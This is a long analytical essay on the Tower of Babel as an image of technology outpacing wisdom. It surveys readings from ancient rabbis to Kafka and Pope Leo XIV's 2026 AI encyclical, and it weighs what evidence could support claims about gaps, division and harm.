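# Whether Wisdom Can Keep Pace with Technology, and the Tower of Babel as an Image of the Problem

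## The Babel story and the claims drawn from it

The Tower of Babel is a story of nine verses in Genesis, the first book of the Bible. People who share one language begin to build a city and a tower, God confuses their speech, and they scatter across the earth. Readers have long taken the story as an account of where the world's languages came from, or as a warning against pride. Many recent writers on technology use it as a picture of a society whose technology has advanced faster than its judgment, and whose members can no longer understand one another.

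Some writers worry that wisdom is falling behind technology without mentioning the tower. Geoff Mulgan's *Loops for Wisdom* (2021), a study of how institutions might become wiser, opens with Isaac Asimov's complaint that "science gathers knowledge faster than society gathers wisdom". Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) says that wisdom "lags dangerously behind" power. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, doubts that our social and political systems are mature enough for the "almost unimaginable power" that AI will bring. Pope Leo XIV's letter on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), published four months later, expresses the worry through the Babel story, saying that humanity must choose between a new Tower of Babel and a city that it shares with God.

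### The nine verses

The wording here follows the 1985 Jewish Publication Society translation, as printed in the Posen Library's *The Tower of Babel*. In verse 1, everyone on earth has the same language and the same words. In verse 2, they migrate from the east and settle in a valley in the land of Shinar (southern Mesopotamia).

In verse 3, the people of Shinar say to one another, "Come, let us make bricks and burn them hard," before anyone mentions what the bricks are for. The narrator adds that they used brick instead of stone, and bitumen, a natural tar, as mortar. He may be comparing Babylonian materials with those of his own country, according to TIPs' *Translation commentary on Genesis 11:3*. Fired brick was an advanced product. Mesopotamian builders used plain mudbrick wherever they could, Zondervan Academic explains, and kept baked brick for damp places and the outer shells of important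 buildings. Archaeologists have found no baked brick older than the late fourth millennium BCE. Bitumen was expensive because workers had to heat it, but brick soaked in it was as durable as stone.

In verse 4, the builders plan a city and a tower "with its top in the sky". They say they want to make a name for themselves and are afraid that otherwise they will be scattered all over the world.

God then comes down to look (verse 5). A close reading on Oxford University Press's blog notes the irony that a tower meant to reach the heavens is too small to see from there. In verse 6 God remarks that if this is how they have begun, as one people with one language, "nothing that they may propose to do will be out of their reach". In verse 7 God resolves to confound their speech so that they will not understand one another. In verse 8 God scatters them over the face of the earth and they stop building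 the city, but nobody knocks the tower down. Verse 9 explains the name with a pun: Babel, the Hebrew name for Babylon, sounds like *balal*, "confound".

The word "wisdom" does not appear in these verses, and the narrator never says that the builders lacked it or makes clear what they did wrong. Interpreters have explained their offense in very different ways. A modern writer who wants the story to be about wisdom has to bring the idea in from elsewhere. In an opinion piece about AI, Maginnis takes it from the Book of Proverbs, where the fear of the Lord is the beginning of wisdom, and faults the builders for rejecting it.

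In verse 6, God is concerned about the people's unity and common language, which give them their power. The programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) points out in *The Tower Keeps Rising* that God leaves them their bricks and the knowledge of how to make them, and removes only their ability to understand one another. This fits the modern thesis awkwardly, because people who lament a divided society usually think unity would help it handle its tools safely, whereas in Genesis unity makes the tools formidable.

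The order of events also fits the modern versions poorly. The builders fear being scattered before they start, and they build the city to prevent it. God then deliberately scatters them, whereas in the modern versions the division grows out of the project itself. Leo XIV makes this change in his retelling when he writes that if people build a city on pride and self-sufficiency, "communication breaks down", and names no one as the cause. Whatever its merits as theology, the idea that a technology can divide its own makers is not in the nine verses and needs evidence from elsewhere.

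### Four claims

Writers who use the Babel image tend to treat several claims as one. The Brownstone Institute's *Babel Moments*, an essay on the world since 2020, blames "human ingenuity running ahead of wisdom" and says in the same passage that people can no longer communicate, as if the first obviously caused the second. The thesis contains four claims, and an imaginary street where all the residents have bought doorbell cameras can illustrate each of them.

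- The gap claim: technological power grows faster than moral and institutional wisdom. Every house has a camera within a year, and nobody has worked out what the cameras may film or who may see the pictures.
- The division claim: this gap splits the people who build and use the technology. Neighbours who used to settle things over the fence now quarrel about footage and stop speaking.
- The group claim: the split happens because people cooperate mainly within groups, which language helps to mark. Families with the same mother tongue share their recordings with each other and with no one else.
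- The harm claim: the split leaves people worse off or in greater danger. A burglar works his way down the street, and no one identifies him because each half of the street holds half the pictures.

Each claim after the first assumes the one before it. A gap must exist before it can divide people, and a division must exist before it can have a cause or do harm. But none of the claims follows from the one before it, so any of them could be false even if the earlier ones are true.

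A gap between wisdom and technology can lead to catastrophe without dividing anyone. A united people could agree unanimously to release a dangerous organism. The financial crash of 2008 is a real example. A NASA article (2013) on the difference between knowledge and judgment describes banks and regulators full of capable people, recruited from the same top business schools, who nevertheless made mistakes that destroyed millions of jobs. The article's account doesn't involve any failure of these people to understand one another. People also divide for reasons unrelated to technology, as when a family falls out over a will.

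A split need not follow group lines either. In *Why the Past 10 Years of American Life Have Been Uniquely Stupid* (The Atlantic, 2022), a widely read essay about social media, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt insists that Babel is about the fragmentation of everything and is "not a story about tribalism". Mind Matters (2024), a site that comments on AI, instead uses Babel as an image of "fragmentation into tribal battles". Inframethodology's *An Infamous Device* recounts a much older reading by Dante, who turned the confusion of tongues into something like an allegory of the division of labour, in which the builders are divided by trade rather than by tribe.

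Ronacher's own example is closer to Dante's than to a tribal one. It concerns programmers who work with AI agents, programs that can change code on their own. In the past, a programmer who wanted to change a colleague's storage system had to read the colleague's code and ask questions, and through that conversation both learned whether they still understood the system. Now one developer can have an agent add a login method while another has one rebuild the database. Each change may be reasonable in isolation, but neither developer has had to talk to the other. This is one experienced developer's impression, and he offers no measurements, but he describes a plausible way for a tool to separate its users without any hostility between them.

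Some critics accept that people are divided but question the claim that division does harm. A reply to Haidt in Law & Liberty warns that a less contentious society might be peaceful but authoritarian, because dissenting views would go unheard or be suppressed. In *Are We A Tower of Babel?*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson grants that disunity has brought down some civilisations but thinks few have declined because people communicated worse. He mostly blames falling fertility. Hanson asserts this in a few lines without arguing it case by case, so it is weak historical evidence.

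### Power, wisdom and fragmentation

According to Harvard Magazine's *James Watson and Edward O. Wilson*, the biologist E. O. Wilson told a Harvard audience in 2009 that humanity's real problem was having "paleolithic emotions; medieval institutions; and god-like technology". His formula is useful because it separates what goes on in people from what goes on in their institutions, a distinction the word "wisdom" obscures.

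Technological power is the size of the effects, good or bad, that people can produce with tools such as vaccines or nerve gas. Many tools take many people to make or use, so this power depends partly on cooperation, which is the point of verse 6. Dividing the builders could therefore reduce their power and narrow the gap between it and their wisdom, as happens in Genesis.

Moral wisdom is people's ability to judge which ends are worth pursuing and their readiness to act on that judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wisdom in Contemporary Analytic Philosophy* (2026) describes a dispute among philosophers over whether wisdom requires this readiness. Dennis Whitcomb holds that someone who knows how to live well, but is too depressed to want to, may still be wise and well worth asking for advice. John Kekes took the opposite view in 1983, writing that wisdom "ought also to show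 in the man who has it". The gap claim needs a definition that includes readiness, because good judgment has no restraining effect unless people act on it.

Measuring wisdom is a further, serious difficulty for anyone who wants to test the thesis with numbers. In *Philosophical Foundations for the Study of Wisdom*, Jason Swartwood (2022) describes practical wisdom as a reliable grasp of how to live and conduct oneself, and argues that its study needs philosophy as well as empirical science. In earlier work, he also doubted that psychologists' questionnaires measure practical wisdom, arguing that wisdom is an ideal and that no survey can establish what the ideal requires. If he is right, no one can test the thesis simply by comparing the growth of wisdom with the growth of computing power.

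Institutional wisdom is the ability of laws, treaties, professions and organisations to foresee harm, agree on limits and correct mistakes. Mulgan describes wisdom, in both institutions and individuals, as a loop of thinking through an action's likely effects, acting, and learning from what happens. An institution's wisdom also depends on more than its members' good sense. *Wise Collectives*, a philosophical essay that builds on work by Christian List and Philip Pettit, gives the example of a three-person university committee deciding whether to grant a lecturer tenure, a permanent post. The rule requires excellence in both teaching and research. One member finds the candidate excellent only in teaching, another only in research, and the third in both. A two-to-one majority therefore finds her excellent in each area, so under the rule she should get tenure. But if the members vote directly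 on tenure, she loses by two to one. The committee contradicts itself even though each member reasons consistently, and the outcome depends on the voting procedure. This is one reason to judge institutions separately from the people in them.

Fragmentation is the loss of a group's ability to understand one another, trust one another or act together. These losses can happen separately. At Babel, people stop building once they can't understand one another, and the story includes nothing about trust. Ronacher's programmers lose understanding first, but the software keeps growing. A survey that finds rising distrust therefore measures only one part of fragmentation, and understanding and joint action need their own measures.

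### What would count for or against each claim

Supporters of the gap claim often cite harms as evidence. Life Itself's *Wisdom Gap*, for example, points to the growing climate and mental health crises. But harm can have causes other than a shortage of wisdom, such as bad luck, or a conflict of interest in which some people foresee the damage and profit from it. And if every disaster proves the gap, it is hard to see what could disprove it. A fairer test is to compare, across technologies, how long people took to put effective limits in place once they could foresee a danger. Delays that stay long or lengthen as the tools become more powerful would support the claim. Shorter delays would count against it, as would cases in which people restrained a dangerous technology before it did damage.

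The order of events matters most for the division claim. The best support would be a community that cooperated well, acquired a new technology before it had rules for it, and then split, while similar communities without the technology stayed together. A split that began before the technology arrived would count against the claim. If the split came afterwards, it would still be unclear whether the gap caused it or whether the technology would have divided people even under the wisest rules.

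If the group claim is right, people should give more to members of their own group than to equally deserving outsiders, and disputes over a technology should divide people along lines such as language. The claim would be weaker if people cooperated with outsiders about as readily as with their own group, or if the worst divisions were within groups.

Testing the harm claim requires comparing divided people with united people who have the same tools. More accidents or worse losses among the divided people would support the claim. If they do as well or better, perhaps because rivals catch each other's errors, that would count against it.

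No single kind of evidence bears on all of these claims. In the table, a public-goods game is an experiment in which each player gains by keeping money, though all gain more if everyone contributes.

| Kind of evidence | What it can test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Genesis and its interpreters | Whether the image fits the thesis | A story cannot show how technology affects people |
| Philosophical argument | Whether the conclusions follow from the premises | The premises may be false |
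| Formal models | Under which conditions delay or rivalry raises risk | Results depend on the modeller's assumptions |
| Historical cases | Whether a gap, a split or a timely restraint has occurred, and in what order | Writers pick the cases, and disasters are easier to remember than near misses |
| Public-goods games and similar experiments | Whether people favour their own group when other conditions are equal | Small stakes and short encounters |
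| Research on language | Whether language itself divides people | Language borders often coincide with political and economic ones |
| Studies of social media | Whether people change when they gain or give up a technology | Effects may differ by country, platform and length of use |
| The record of AI up to December 2026 | Whether rules and cooperation are keeping up with a technology that is still gaining power | The outcome is not yet known |

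## How the story has been read, from Jubilees to Leo XIV

Readers have explained the builders' offence in different ways for more than two thousand years, and they disagree most about the scattering. Some see it as a penalty, others see it as a rescue or even a gift, and a few writers say the builders caused it themselves. Anyone who uses the tower in an argument about technology also adopts one of these readings, often without noticing.

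### Pride and punishment

The oldest surviving interpretation comes from Jubilees, a Jewish retelling of Genesis from the second century BCE. In it, the builders want to climb the tower into heaven, a motive that Genesis doesn't give them. In 3 Baruch, a vision of the heavens from the first centuries CE, they try to drill into the sky to find out whether it is clay, brass or iron. An essay on OUPblog traces the idea of an attack on heaven through the philosopher Philo of Alexandria, the Talmud and an Aramaic translation of Genesis. These readers drew on other passages of the Bible, such as Genesis 10:8–10, which mentions a mighty hunter named Nimrod whose kingdom included Babel. They made him the tower's wicked leader.

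The rabbis of the Talmud knew they were adding to the story. In a passage that the Posen Library sets beside the nine verses, they ask what the builders' sin was and admit that the Torah does not say. The school of Rabbi Sheila suggests that the builders meant to cut into the sky with axes to let its water out. Scholars in the land of Israel laughed at this, since people with such a plan would have built on a mountain. Another rabbi divides the builders into three parties: one wanted to live in heaven, one to worship idols there and one to make war on it. The ancient readers come closest to the division claim in his version, where the builders disagree about the tower's purpose before God confuses their language.

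Josephus, a Jewish historian of the first century CE, has Nimrod promise a tower too high for a second flood to cover. He also reads the builders' fear of being scattered, at the end of verse 4, as disobedience, because God had told people after the flood to fill the earth (Genesis 9:1). The biblical scholar J. Richard Middleton accepts this link between the two passages in *The Deceptive Simplicity of Babel* (2012). Augustine, writing in the early fifth century, saw the offence as prideful defiance of God and thought the penalty matched it. Since rulers give orders with the tongue, he reasoned, God struck at the tongue, so that people who had ignored his commands could not make their own understood.

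The pride reading depends mostly on two phrases in verse 4, and neither supports it well. One is the tower's "top in the sky". David Smith (1996), in *What Hope After Babel?*, points out that Deuteronomy describes enemy cities with walls up to heaven, which plainly means that the walls are high. Most scholars now identify the tower as a ziggurat, a stepped Mesopotamian temple tower. John Walton, writing in Christianity Today, explains that people built ziggurats so that a god could come down, not so that they could climb to heaven.

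The other phrase is "make a name". Walton considers the wish for a lasting name normal and harmless, and OUPblog notes that King David makes a name for himself in 2 Samuel 8:13 without being punished. Smith reads the same verse less kindly, because David earned that name by killing 18,000 Edomites and putting garrisons in their country. If Smith is right, the phrase does suggest a wrong at Babel, but it would be conquest rather than an insult to God.

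Verse 4 also ends with the builders' fear, which OUPblog calls the opposite of pride. On this view, the builders are a small group hunkering down in a large new world, and the scattering makes them do what God created people to do.

Modern writers on technology take most of their moral from the pride reading. That reading fits the gap claim, because people who overrate themselves lack moral wisdom. It doesn't support the division claim, because Augustine's builders would have gone on understanding one another if God had not intervened.

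### The fallen brick

One rabbinic tale faults the builders for how they treated one another rather than for their attitude to heaven. It comes from chapter 24 of *Pirkei de-Rabbi Eliezer*, a retelling of the Bible from Genesis to the wilderness years that an editor probably compiled in the eighth or ninth century, according to Sefaria's *Pirkei DeRabbi Eliezer*. The chapter opens with Nimrod, who misjudges the danger from God and proposes to meet it with engineering. In the Steinsaltz Center's version, he urges his people to build high because God's power to destroy "is only with water".

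Rabbi Phineas then turns to verse 3. He says the land had no stone, so the people baked bricks and built a tower seven mils high, roughly seven kilometres. Workers carried bricks up an eastern ramp and came down a western one. Nobody paid attention if a man fell and died, but if a brick fell, "they sat down and wept" (in the translation on Sefaria) and asked when another would come up in its place.

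The builders' priorities are horrible but logical, since each brick near the top had been fired and carried up several kilometres, while another labourer was always waiting at the bottom. 3 Baruch has an earlier, similar story, in which a woman goes into labour while making bricks and her overseers will not let her stop. In both tales the builders are highly skilled but have forgotten what the work is for. No other ancient reading comes as close to the modern idea of a gap between technological power and moral wisdom.

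The builders have lost sight of it together, however. A later commentary in Sefaria's *Hammer and a Nail* describes a generation with one language and the same ideas, "unanimously convinced" that a political society was the aim of its existence. In *Pirkei de-Rabbi Eliezer*, the builders start fighting only after God has confused their speech. Unable to understand one another, they take up their swords and kill half the world. So the tale supports the gap claim and the harm claim, but not the division claim, because it attributes the division to a miracle. The tale also dates from more than a thousand years after the story it explains, and it is evidence of what its author feared from great building projects rather than of what such projects do.

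### A story about empire

Some modern scholars think the builders' offence was their unity itself. Christoph Uehlinger made the fullest case in a German study of 1990, which Smith summarises. Uehlinger collected royal inscriptions from Assyria, the empire that dominated Mesopotamia before Babylon did, and found that the kings repeatedly boasted of having built cities, made a name, ruled the world and given its peoples "one speech". In an inscription that Middleton quotes, Sargon II says he caused peoples with strange tongues "to accept a single voice".

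Uehlinger takes "one speech" as a metaphor for submission. Conquered peoples speak with one voice because the king allows them no other. If the Genesis writer knew this phrase, verse 1 describes a conquered world rather than a golden age of understanding, and the "same words" are the builders' rallying cry in verses 3 and 4. André LaCocque, another biblical scholar, compares the builders' speech to Newspeak, the shrunken official language in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The Hebrew allows this comparison, since the expression for "the same words" can also mean "few words".

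Several others have read the story this way. J. Severino Croatto, a liberation theologian, read it from the perspective of peoples who had lived under empires. Van der Kooij gave *The City of Babel and Assyrian Imperialism* as the opening lecture of an international meeting, and remarked that the story explained why he had to speak in a language that was not his own.

Middleton also finds a parallel in Exodus. The builders of Babel say "Come, let us build" a city, "lest" they scatter. In Exodus 1:10 Pharaoh says, "Come, let us deal shrewdly" with the Israelites, "lest" they multiply and escape. Both want to stop people from moving away, and both projects involve bricks and cities. In Exodus, God then comes down to free the slaves and judge Egypt in the same act. Middleton suspects that when God comes down at Babel, the confusion of languages likewise punishes an empire and frees the people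 under it.

The obvious objection is that the nine verses mention no king, soldier or slave. Middleton concedes this, but suggests that the story's author may have left out the violence because Babylon wanted to be seen as orderly and peaceful. Readers would then have to look beneath the surface of the story, as they would in Babylon itself. This explanation is ingenious, but an omission can support almost any theory. The wording the story shares with Exodus is better evidence because anyone can check it.

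Bible Odyssey's *The Tower of Babel (Gen 11:1-9)* concludes that an editor probably added the story to Genesis after the exile, the period in the sixth century BCE when Babylon held many Judeans captive. An author of that time had good reason to mock Babylon but less reason to write about Assyria, which had already fallen, so Uehlinger has to suppose an earlier Assyrian version that someone later revised. Middleton avoids this step by suggesting that the author condensed the whole history of Mesopotamian empires into one tale.

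Smith draws another point from verse 6 that bears directly on technology. After the flood, God promised never to send another. If the builders' wrongdoing kept growing, with nothing beyond their reach, it could lead to the kind of ruin that had made the first flood necessary. On Smith's reading, God therefore scatters them early, as a mild measure to prevent a catastrophe.

### Hiebert's case and the replies

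In 2007 Theodore Hiebert, then at McCormick Theological Seminary in Chicago, rejected both the pride reading and the empire reading. He argued in the *Journal of Biblical Literature* that the story explains how the world came to have many cultures, and that God punishes nobody in it. The Christian Century set out his reasons and asked other scholars for their views in *Is the Tower of Babel wobbling?*

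Hiebert thinks it is a mistake to treat the tower as the crime, because in verse 8 the people stop building the city and the narrator no longer mentions the tower. He takes "with its top in the sky" as an ordinary Near Eastern phrase for something tall. He also thinks translators have made God sound angrier than the Hebrew does. The verb in verse 7 means "mix", as a cook mixes ingredients, and the verb in verse 8 can mean "disperse" as easily as "scatter". In *Genesis 11:1-9*, Hiebert (2007) translates God's words as "let us mix there their language". Finally, he argues that the narrator of the stories before the flood names the disobedience and then the punishment, but names neither at Babel. Hiebert concludes that the builders are bold but harmless people who want to stay together, and that God wants a varied world instead.

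Several prominent scholars agreed with much of this. Walter Brueggemann thought the article was "down the right track", and Richard Elliott Friedman said he did not think the story was about pride or empire. Ronald Hendel was unconvinced. He granted that the story explains the origin of cultures but thought it also mocks Babylon's greatness. He noted that in the second half God systematically reverses what the humans did and hoped for in the first. God's "Look" in verse 6 also echoes the "See" of Genesis 3:22, just before God expels Adam and Eve from the garden. Hiebert hears no alarm in that word and takes it as a plain way to begin a description.

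Two replies in the same journal, Strong's *Shattering the image of God* (2008) and LaCocque's *Whatever Happened in the Valley of Shinar?* (2009), defended the older view that the story is about human pride and divine punishment. Strong's title refers to Genesis 1, where God makes humanity in his own image. LaCocque drew attention to the setting, since valleys have bad associations elsewhere in the Bible and are an odd place to start building toward the sky.

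Middleton concedes more to Hiebert, agreeing that the narrator names no sin and does not accuse the builders of arrogance toward God. But he denies that this means there was no sin. Hiebert had claimed that making a name is always honourable in the Bible, and Middleton answers that many of the biblical figures who do so are conquerors or rebels. He also finds it paradoxical that, on Hiebert's reading, God overrules the builders' wish for a single culture but the narrator finds nothing wrong with it.

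Hiebert's translation counts against the most positive version of his view. Even with the milder verbs, God mixes the people's language so "that they will not understand one another's language", and then scatters them, as they had feared. This need not be a punishment, but it is still a loss, and readers who treat the scattering as purely good have to account for that loss.

Hughes (2025), in *Linguistic incommensurability at the tower of Babel*, asks how much the builders lost when their language was confused. He borrows a contrast between two views of language from the philosopher Charles Taylor. On the less common view, which Hughes prefers, a language carries a whole background of shared understanding, and people who lose it no longer quite live in the same world. They could still come to understand one another, but each side would have to change how it understood itself. Many people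 instead think of words as labels for things that exist independently of language. If that were all, the builders would have needed only to learn each other's words, and it is hard to see why they gave up and left. Hughes acknowledges that the text does not explain how the confusion led to the scattering, but his account supplies a plausible connection.

The idea that God wants separate peoples has also been misused. Smith, who welcomes the diversity of languages, notes that defenders of apartheid in South Africa appealed to Babel. Hiebert's article doesn't support them, because a God who delights in variety need not want anyone to live apart. But the misuse shows that a reader can accept division as God's will and still be wrong about whom it benefits.

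### Kafka's city

Franz Kafka wrote a version in which God does nothing. "The City Coat of Arms", a story of about two pages published posthumously in 1931, opens with the work in good order, perhaps too good. The planners give as much thought to signposts, interpreters, workers' lodgings and connecting roads as if they had centuries to finish. People generally believe that no pace of building is too slow.

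They expect technology to progress, so they see little point in straining now. The idea of a tower to heaven, once people have grasped it, will never disappear, so somebody is bound to finish the job. The art of building keeps improving, and a year's work today may take six months in a century's time, with a result that will last longer. The next generation will probably find its predecessors' work so poor that it tears everything down and starts again.

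So the people turn from the tower to the workers' city. Every nationality wants the finest quarter, and their quarrels grow into bloody fights. The leaders take the fights as another reason for delay, arguing that the tower needs unity and should wait for general peace. Between battles the people beautify the town, which causes new envy and new battles. Later generations are no different, except that technical skill increases, "and with it occasion for conflict" (in the English text of *The Great Wall of China*). By the second or third generation everyone can see that a tower to heaven is senseless, but they are all too deeply involved to leave. In their songs, the people long for the day when a gigantic fist will smash the city with five blows, which is why the city has a fist on its coat of arms.

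These builders come from several nations and have interpreters from the beginning. Nobody confuses their speech, and they understand one another well enough to want the same streets. They split over the project itself, and their growing skill makes the split worse, because better builders can make finer quarters, which give the neighbours more to envy. The story therefore gives the division claim a mechanism that Genesis lacks. The fights are between nationalities, as the group claim requires, and people who sing about the destruction of their own city are clearly worse off.

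Kafka's story also complicates the idea of wisdom, because its later generations judge correctly that the tower is pointless but lack the readiness to act on that judgment. John Kekes insisted that this readiness is part of moral wisdom. Yet they are trapped as much as foolish, since anyone who left would give up a home that the family had fought over for generations.

Kafka's story still fits the thesis imperfectly. The nations were distinct before the work began, so the project gives existing groups something new to fight about but does not create them. The tower also never goes up, so the builders become dangerous to one another without gaining the power that worries God in verse 6. Because the story is fiction, it can only show that the division claim makes sense as a sequence of events. Establishing whether real builders behave this way would take historical and experimental evidence.

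### Leo XIV's two building sites

Leo XIV's *Magnifica Humanitas* is an encyclical, a formal letter from the pope to the whole Church and often to everyone else. It opens with two building projects from the Bible. At Babel, people rely on themselves and forget where their strength comes from, until they no longer understand one another. Leo sees the same temptation today and calls it the "Babel syndrome". *Build the Wall!* (Shadle, 2026) quotes his description of it as a worship of profit that sacrifices the weak, "a uniformity that neutralizes differences", and the pretence that one language, "even a digital one", can turn everything about a person into data and performance.

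The other project is Nehemiah's. Nehemiah, a Jewish official serving the Persian king, came back to organise the rebuilding of Jerusalem's walls after Babylon had destroyed the city. Leo admires how he called the families together, gave each a section of wall, listened to their worries and dealt with opposition, without imposing solutions from above. Leo says that people who work like this also come to share a language, "not one of uniformity, but one of communion".

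Leo therefore complains both that Babel's builders are too much alike and that they end up unable to communicate. These complaints might seem to conflict, but he reconciles them by distinguishing kinds of unity. He thinks a unity that erases differences will break down, while one that gives each person a part will last. This claim about how societies work could be true, but neither of the two stories he bases it on adequately supports it. In Genesis, the uniform city works very well until God stops it.

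He does not object to building or to machines. The Order of the Holy Sepulchre's *Scegliamo la via di Neemia* reports that he hopes AI can be "a construction site of history" and advises people not to fear it. In *Babel versus Nehemiah*, a friendly and often joking commentary, Jim Stump argues that awareness of distant suffering has grown much faster than anyone's ability to care for the people concerned, so concern for neighbours needs laws, unions, charities and international agreements to reach them. Otherwise, Stump says, Babel wins because it is "better organized". His argument is a version of the gap claim that stresses institutional wisdom.

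Writing in the Jesuit magazine America, Cathleen Chopra-McGowan, a scholar of the Hebrew Bible at Santa Clara University, objected to both halves of the contrast. She allows that an encyclical, like a sermon, may choose its themes, but she thinks Leo chose the less relevant ones. He treats the builders as mistaken about their power, whereas she reads verse 6 as saying that they really have it, and that God scatters them to keep them from gathering too much. She sees a similar pattern in Genesis 3, where God keeps immortality out of human reach. She argues that a world with one language is easier to govern, but also to monitor and manipulate. With AI, she worries more that everything will pass through a single system than that communication will break down.

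Chopra-McGowan's point about power is well founded in the text. It refutes Leo less than it first appears to, because his own description of the Babel syndrome includes the single digital language, as she acknowledges. They disagree mainly about where the danger lies. Leo thinks the trouble with Babel is greatest when people stop understanding one another, while Chopra-McGowan thinks it was worst when they all still understood one another.

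She also thinks Nehemiah makes an awkward hero. He was an imperial administrator who enforced compliance, and in Nehemiah 13 he boasts of his treatment of Judeans who had married foreigners: "I beat some of them and pulled out their hair." According to the preceding verse, he was angry that half the children of these marriages spoke the language of Ashdod, a Philistine city, and could not speak the language of Judah. This makes him a still more awkward example for a writer contrasting him with Babel. Earlier in the book he tells his foreign opponents that they have no share in Jerusalem. His families cooperated admirably, but as one people against others, with language as a test of who belonged. That is close to the group claim and an odd model for a divided world.

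Matthew Shadle, a Catholic theologian who is otherwise sympathetic to the letter, found it jarring to see a wall used as an image of God's kingdom, because Leo's predecessor Francis had made "build bridges, not walls" almost a motto and had warned Christians against a "culture of walls". He worried that the image suggested a Church on the defensive. He then found a reply in paragraph 242 of the encyclical, where Leo turns to the new Jerusalem of the Book of Revelation, whose walls are "no longer defensive fortifications" and whose gates are open to all nations. Shadle concludes that building such walls is not very different from building bridges.

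The reply shows that Leo does not want a fortress, but it does not fully answer Chopra-McGowan, because people with enemies had to build and guard Nehemiah's city, while the city in Revelation comes down from heaven as a gift. Leo reads the wall as an image of the moral limits that people set on technology. Any real limit has to apply to somebody, and those who refuse it will end up outside. Neither Leo's image nor Shadle's defence of it settles how a community should treat them.

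### Division as a limit on power

Robin Hanson takes the idea of a God who limits human power to its logical conclusion. In a post on Overcoming Bias, he counts four events in Genesis that affected all of humanity: the creation, the expulsion from the garden, the flood and Babel. God promised not to repeat the flood but made no such promise after Babel. Hanson infers that this God dislikes it when people gain too much unity, density, knowledge and ease of communication, along with the ability to do whatever they imagine, and is ready to break them up again.

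This is Hanson's guess at how small, devout communities with many children, such as the Amish, will explain the decline of a world civilisation that he expects them to replace. He predicts that they will distrust large-scale unity and human-level AI but accept new materials and energy sources that suit small, self-governing groups. The reading is weak as history, and one commenter under the post pointed out that God would have waited a very long time to punish some ancient civilisations. But it interprets verse 6 rather well, and it gives more weight to the builders' power than the pride reading does.

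The table compares the readings by what each implies for the four claims.

| Reading | What causes the division | Is the division bad? | Which claims it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pride (Jubilees, Augustine) | God, as a penalty | Yes, but the builders deserve it | Gap, loosely |
| The fallen brick (*Pirkei de-Rabbi Eliezer*) | God, after the builders stop valuing lives | Yes, it leads to slaughter | Gap and harm |
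| Empire (Uehlinger, Middleton) | God, who breaks up a forced unity | Bad for the rulers, good for their subjects | None; it counts against harm |
| Diversity (Hiebert) | God, by design | No | None; it counts against harm |
| Kafka's city | The builders' rivalry, which grows with their skill | Yes | Division, group and harm; gap in part |
| *Magnifica Humanitas* | Self-sufficiency and enforced sameness | Yes, though differences are good | Gap, division and harm |
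| Concentrated power (Chopra-McGowan, Hanson) | God, to limit what people can do | Costly, but it limits human power | Gap; it counts against harm |

Only Kafka and Leo present the division as a result of the project itself. The readings that stay closest to verse 6 treat it as a limit on what people can do. These two views lead to opposite advice for people who fear a powerful technology. If division is the harm, they should try to restore trust and a common language. But if it is a safeguard, those efforts could be reckless, because they would recreate the united people for whom nothing is out of reach.

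Which advice is right depends on how much the divided groups can still do alone. Suppose two towns on a river want a dam that neither can afford alone. If they quarrel, no dam gets built, and the people downstream are safe from a burst. If each town can afford its own dam, the same quarrel leaves two dams and no agreement about when to open the gates, and the people downstream are in more danger than before. Genesis describes the first case, since the builders lose their common speech and the work stops. Ronacher's programmers are closer to the second, because their software keeps growing after they have stopped talking. The Babel story can be read as a warning about modern technology in either case, against joint effort in the first and against division in the second.

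## The argument that power grows faster than wisdom

Readers who fault the builders of Babel for poor judgment rarely explain why skilled brickmakers would be bad at deciding what to build. Over the past century, philosophers, scientists and a pope have given four main reasons why power should grow faster than wisdom: technical knowledge accumulates while each person has to form a character from scratch, institutions change more slowly than inventions, evolution shaped people to care about what is near and familiar, and a species cannot learn from a mistake that kills it. Some of these reasons are stronger than others, and they do not all support the same conclusion.

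### Knowledge accumulates, but character starts again

Ord (2020), in *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves Without the Wisdom to Ensure…*, points out that a single human on the savanna was unremarkable beside a lion or a cheetah. People became powerful by cooperating, above all across generations. Parents passed small innovations on to their children, and about a hundred billion people have now contributed to the stock of innovations. The physicist Max Tegmark (2016), in *The Wisdom Race Is Heating Up*, explains that this stock grows faster as it gets larger because people can often use a technology to design another that is twice as powerful.

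Character does not accumulate across generations as technology does. A baby born today can benefit from penicillin at once, but will have to learn patience and honesty from the beginning. Pope Francis makes a version of this argument in paragraph 105 of *Laudato Si'*, his 2015 encyclical on the environment. In the passage, which Life Itself reprints, he writes that "contemporary man has not been trained to use power well", because responsibility, values and conscience have not developed along with technology.

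The contrast is partly unfair, because it compares one person's character with a whole society's technology. Each engineer also has to learn technical skills from the beginning. Societies preserve moral knowledge in laws and customs, much as they preserve technical knowledge in books and machines, so a child in Brazil does not have to rediscover that slavery is wrong.

Power, unlike wisdom, passes easily to people who have done nothing to prepare for it. Someone who could never design a rifle can fire one, but owning a copy of the law doesn't make anyone just. This is a good argument that people's readiness to act well will fall behind their tools. It is a weaker argument that their judgment of what is right will fall behind, because they can write that down and teach it.

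### Institutions change more slowly than inventions

In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn tried to measure the delay, which he called cultural lag. He distinguished material culture, such as houses, factories and machines, from adaptive culture, the laws, customs and policies with which people adjust to material conditions. Material culture often changes first. Until adaptive culture catches up, people live by rules that fit less well than they used to, and less well than the new rules eventually will.

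Ogburn's most detailed case was industrial accidents in the United States. Under the common law, an injured worker had to sue the employer for negligence, and the courts gave employers strong defences, such as the rule that they owed nothing if a fellow worker had caused the injury. This did little harm when most people farmed or worked with hand tools. Ogburn judged that by some point between 1850 and 1870, machines had made accidents common enough to require automatic compensation. When New York's labour department investigated 902 accidents, it found 44 per cent of victims had received nothing, not even their medical expenses. Satisfactory laws did not arrive until about 1915, a lag he put at about half a century.

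A lag of constant length can produce a growing gap if invention speeds up. Suppose a country's rules always suit the tools of fifty years earlier. If tools double in power every fifty years, the rules suit tools half as powerful as those in use. If the doubling time falls to ten years, the same lag leaves the rules suited to tools one thirty-second as powerful as those in use.

In his 1955 essay *Can We Survive Technology?*, the mathematician John von Neumann explained why institutions cannot simply speed up along with technology. He argued that human reaction times and habits set the pace of most activities, so faster machines mainly allowed people to operate over a larger area in the same time. For almost two centuries this was fairly safe, because industry could spread into new territory and countries could combine into larger political units. By 1955 the area affected by technology was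 approaching the size of the earth, which left no room for further expansion. He feared that even a minor invention in nuclear weapons could decide a war before the other side had time to devise a countermeasure.

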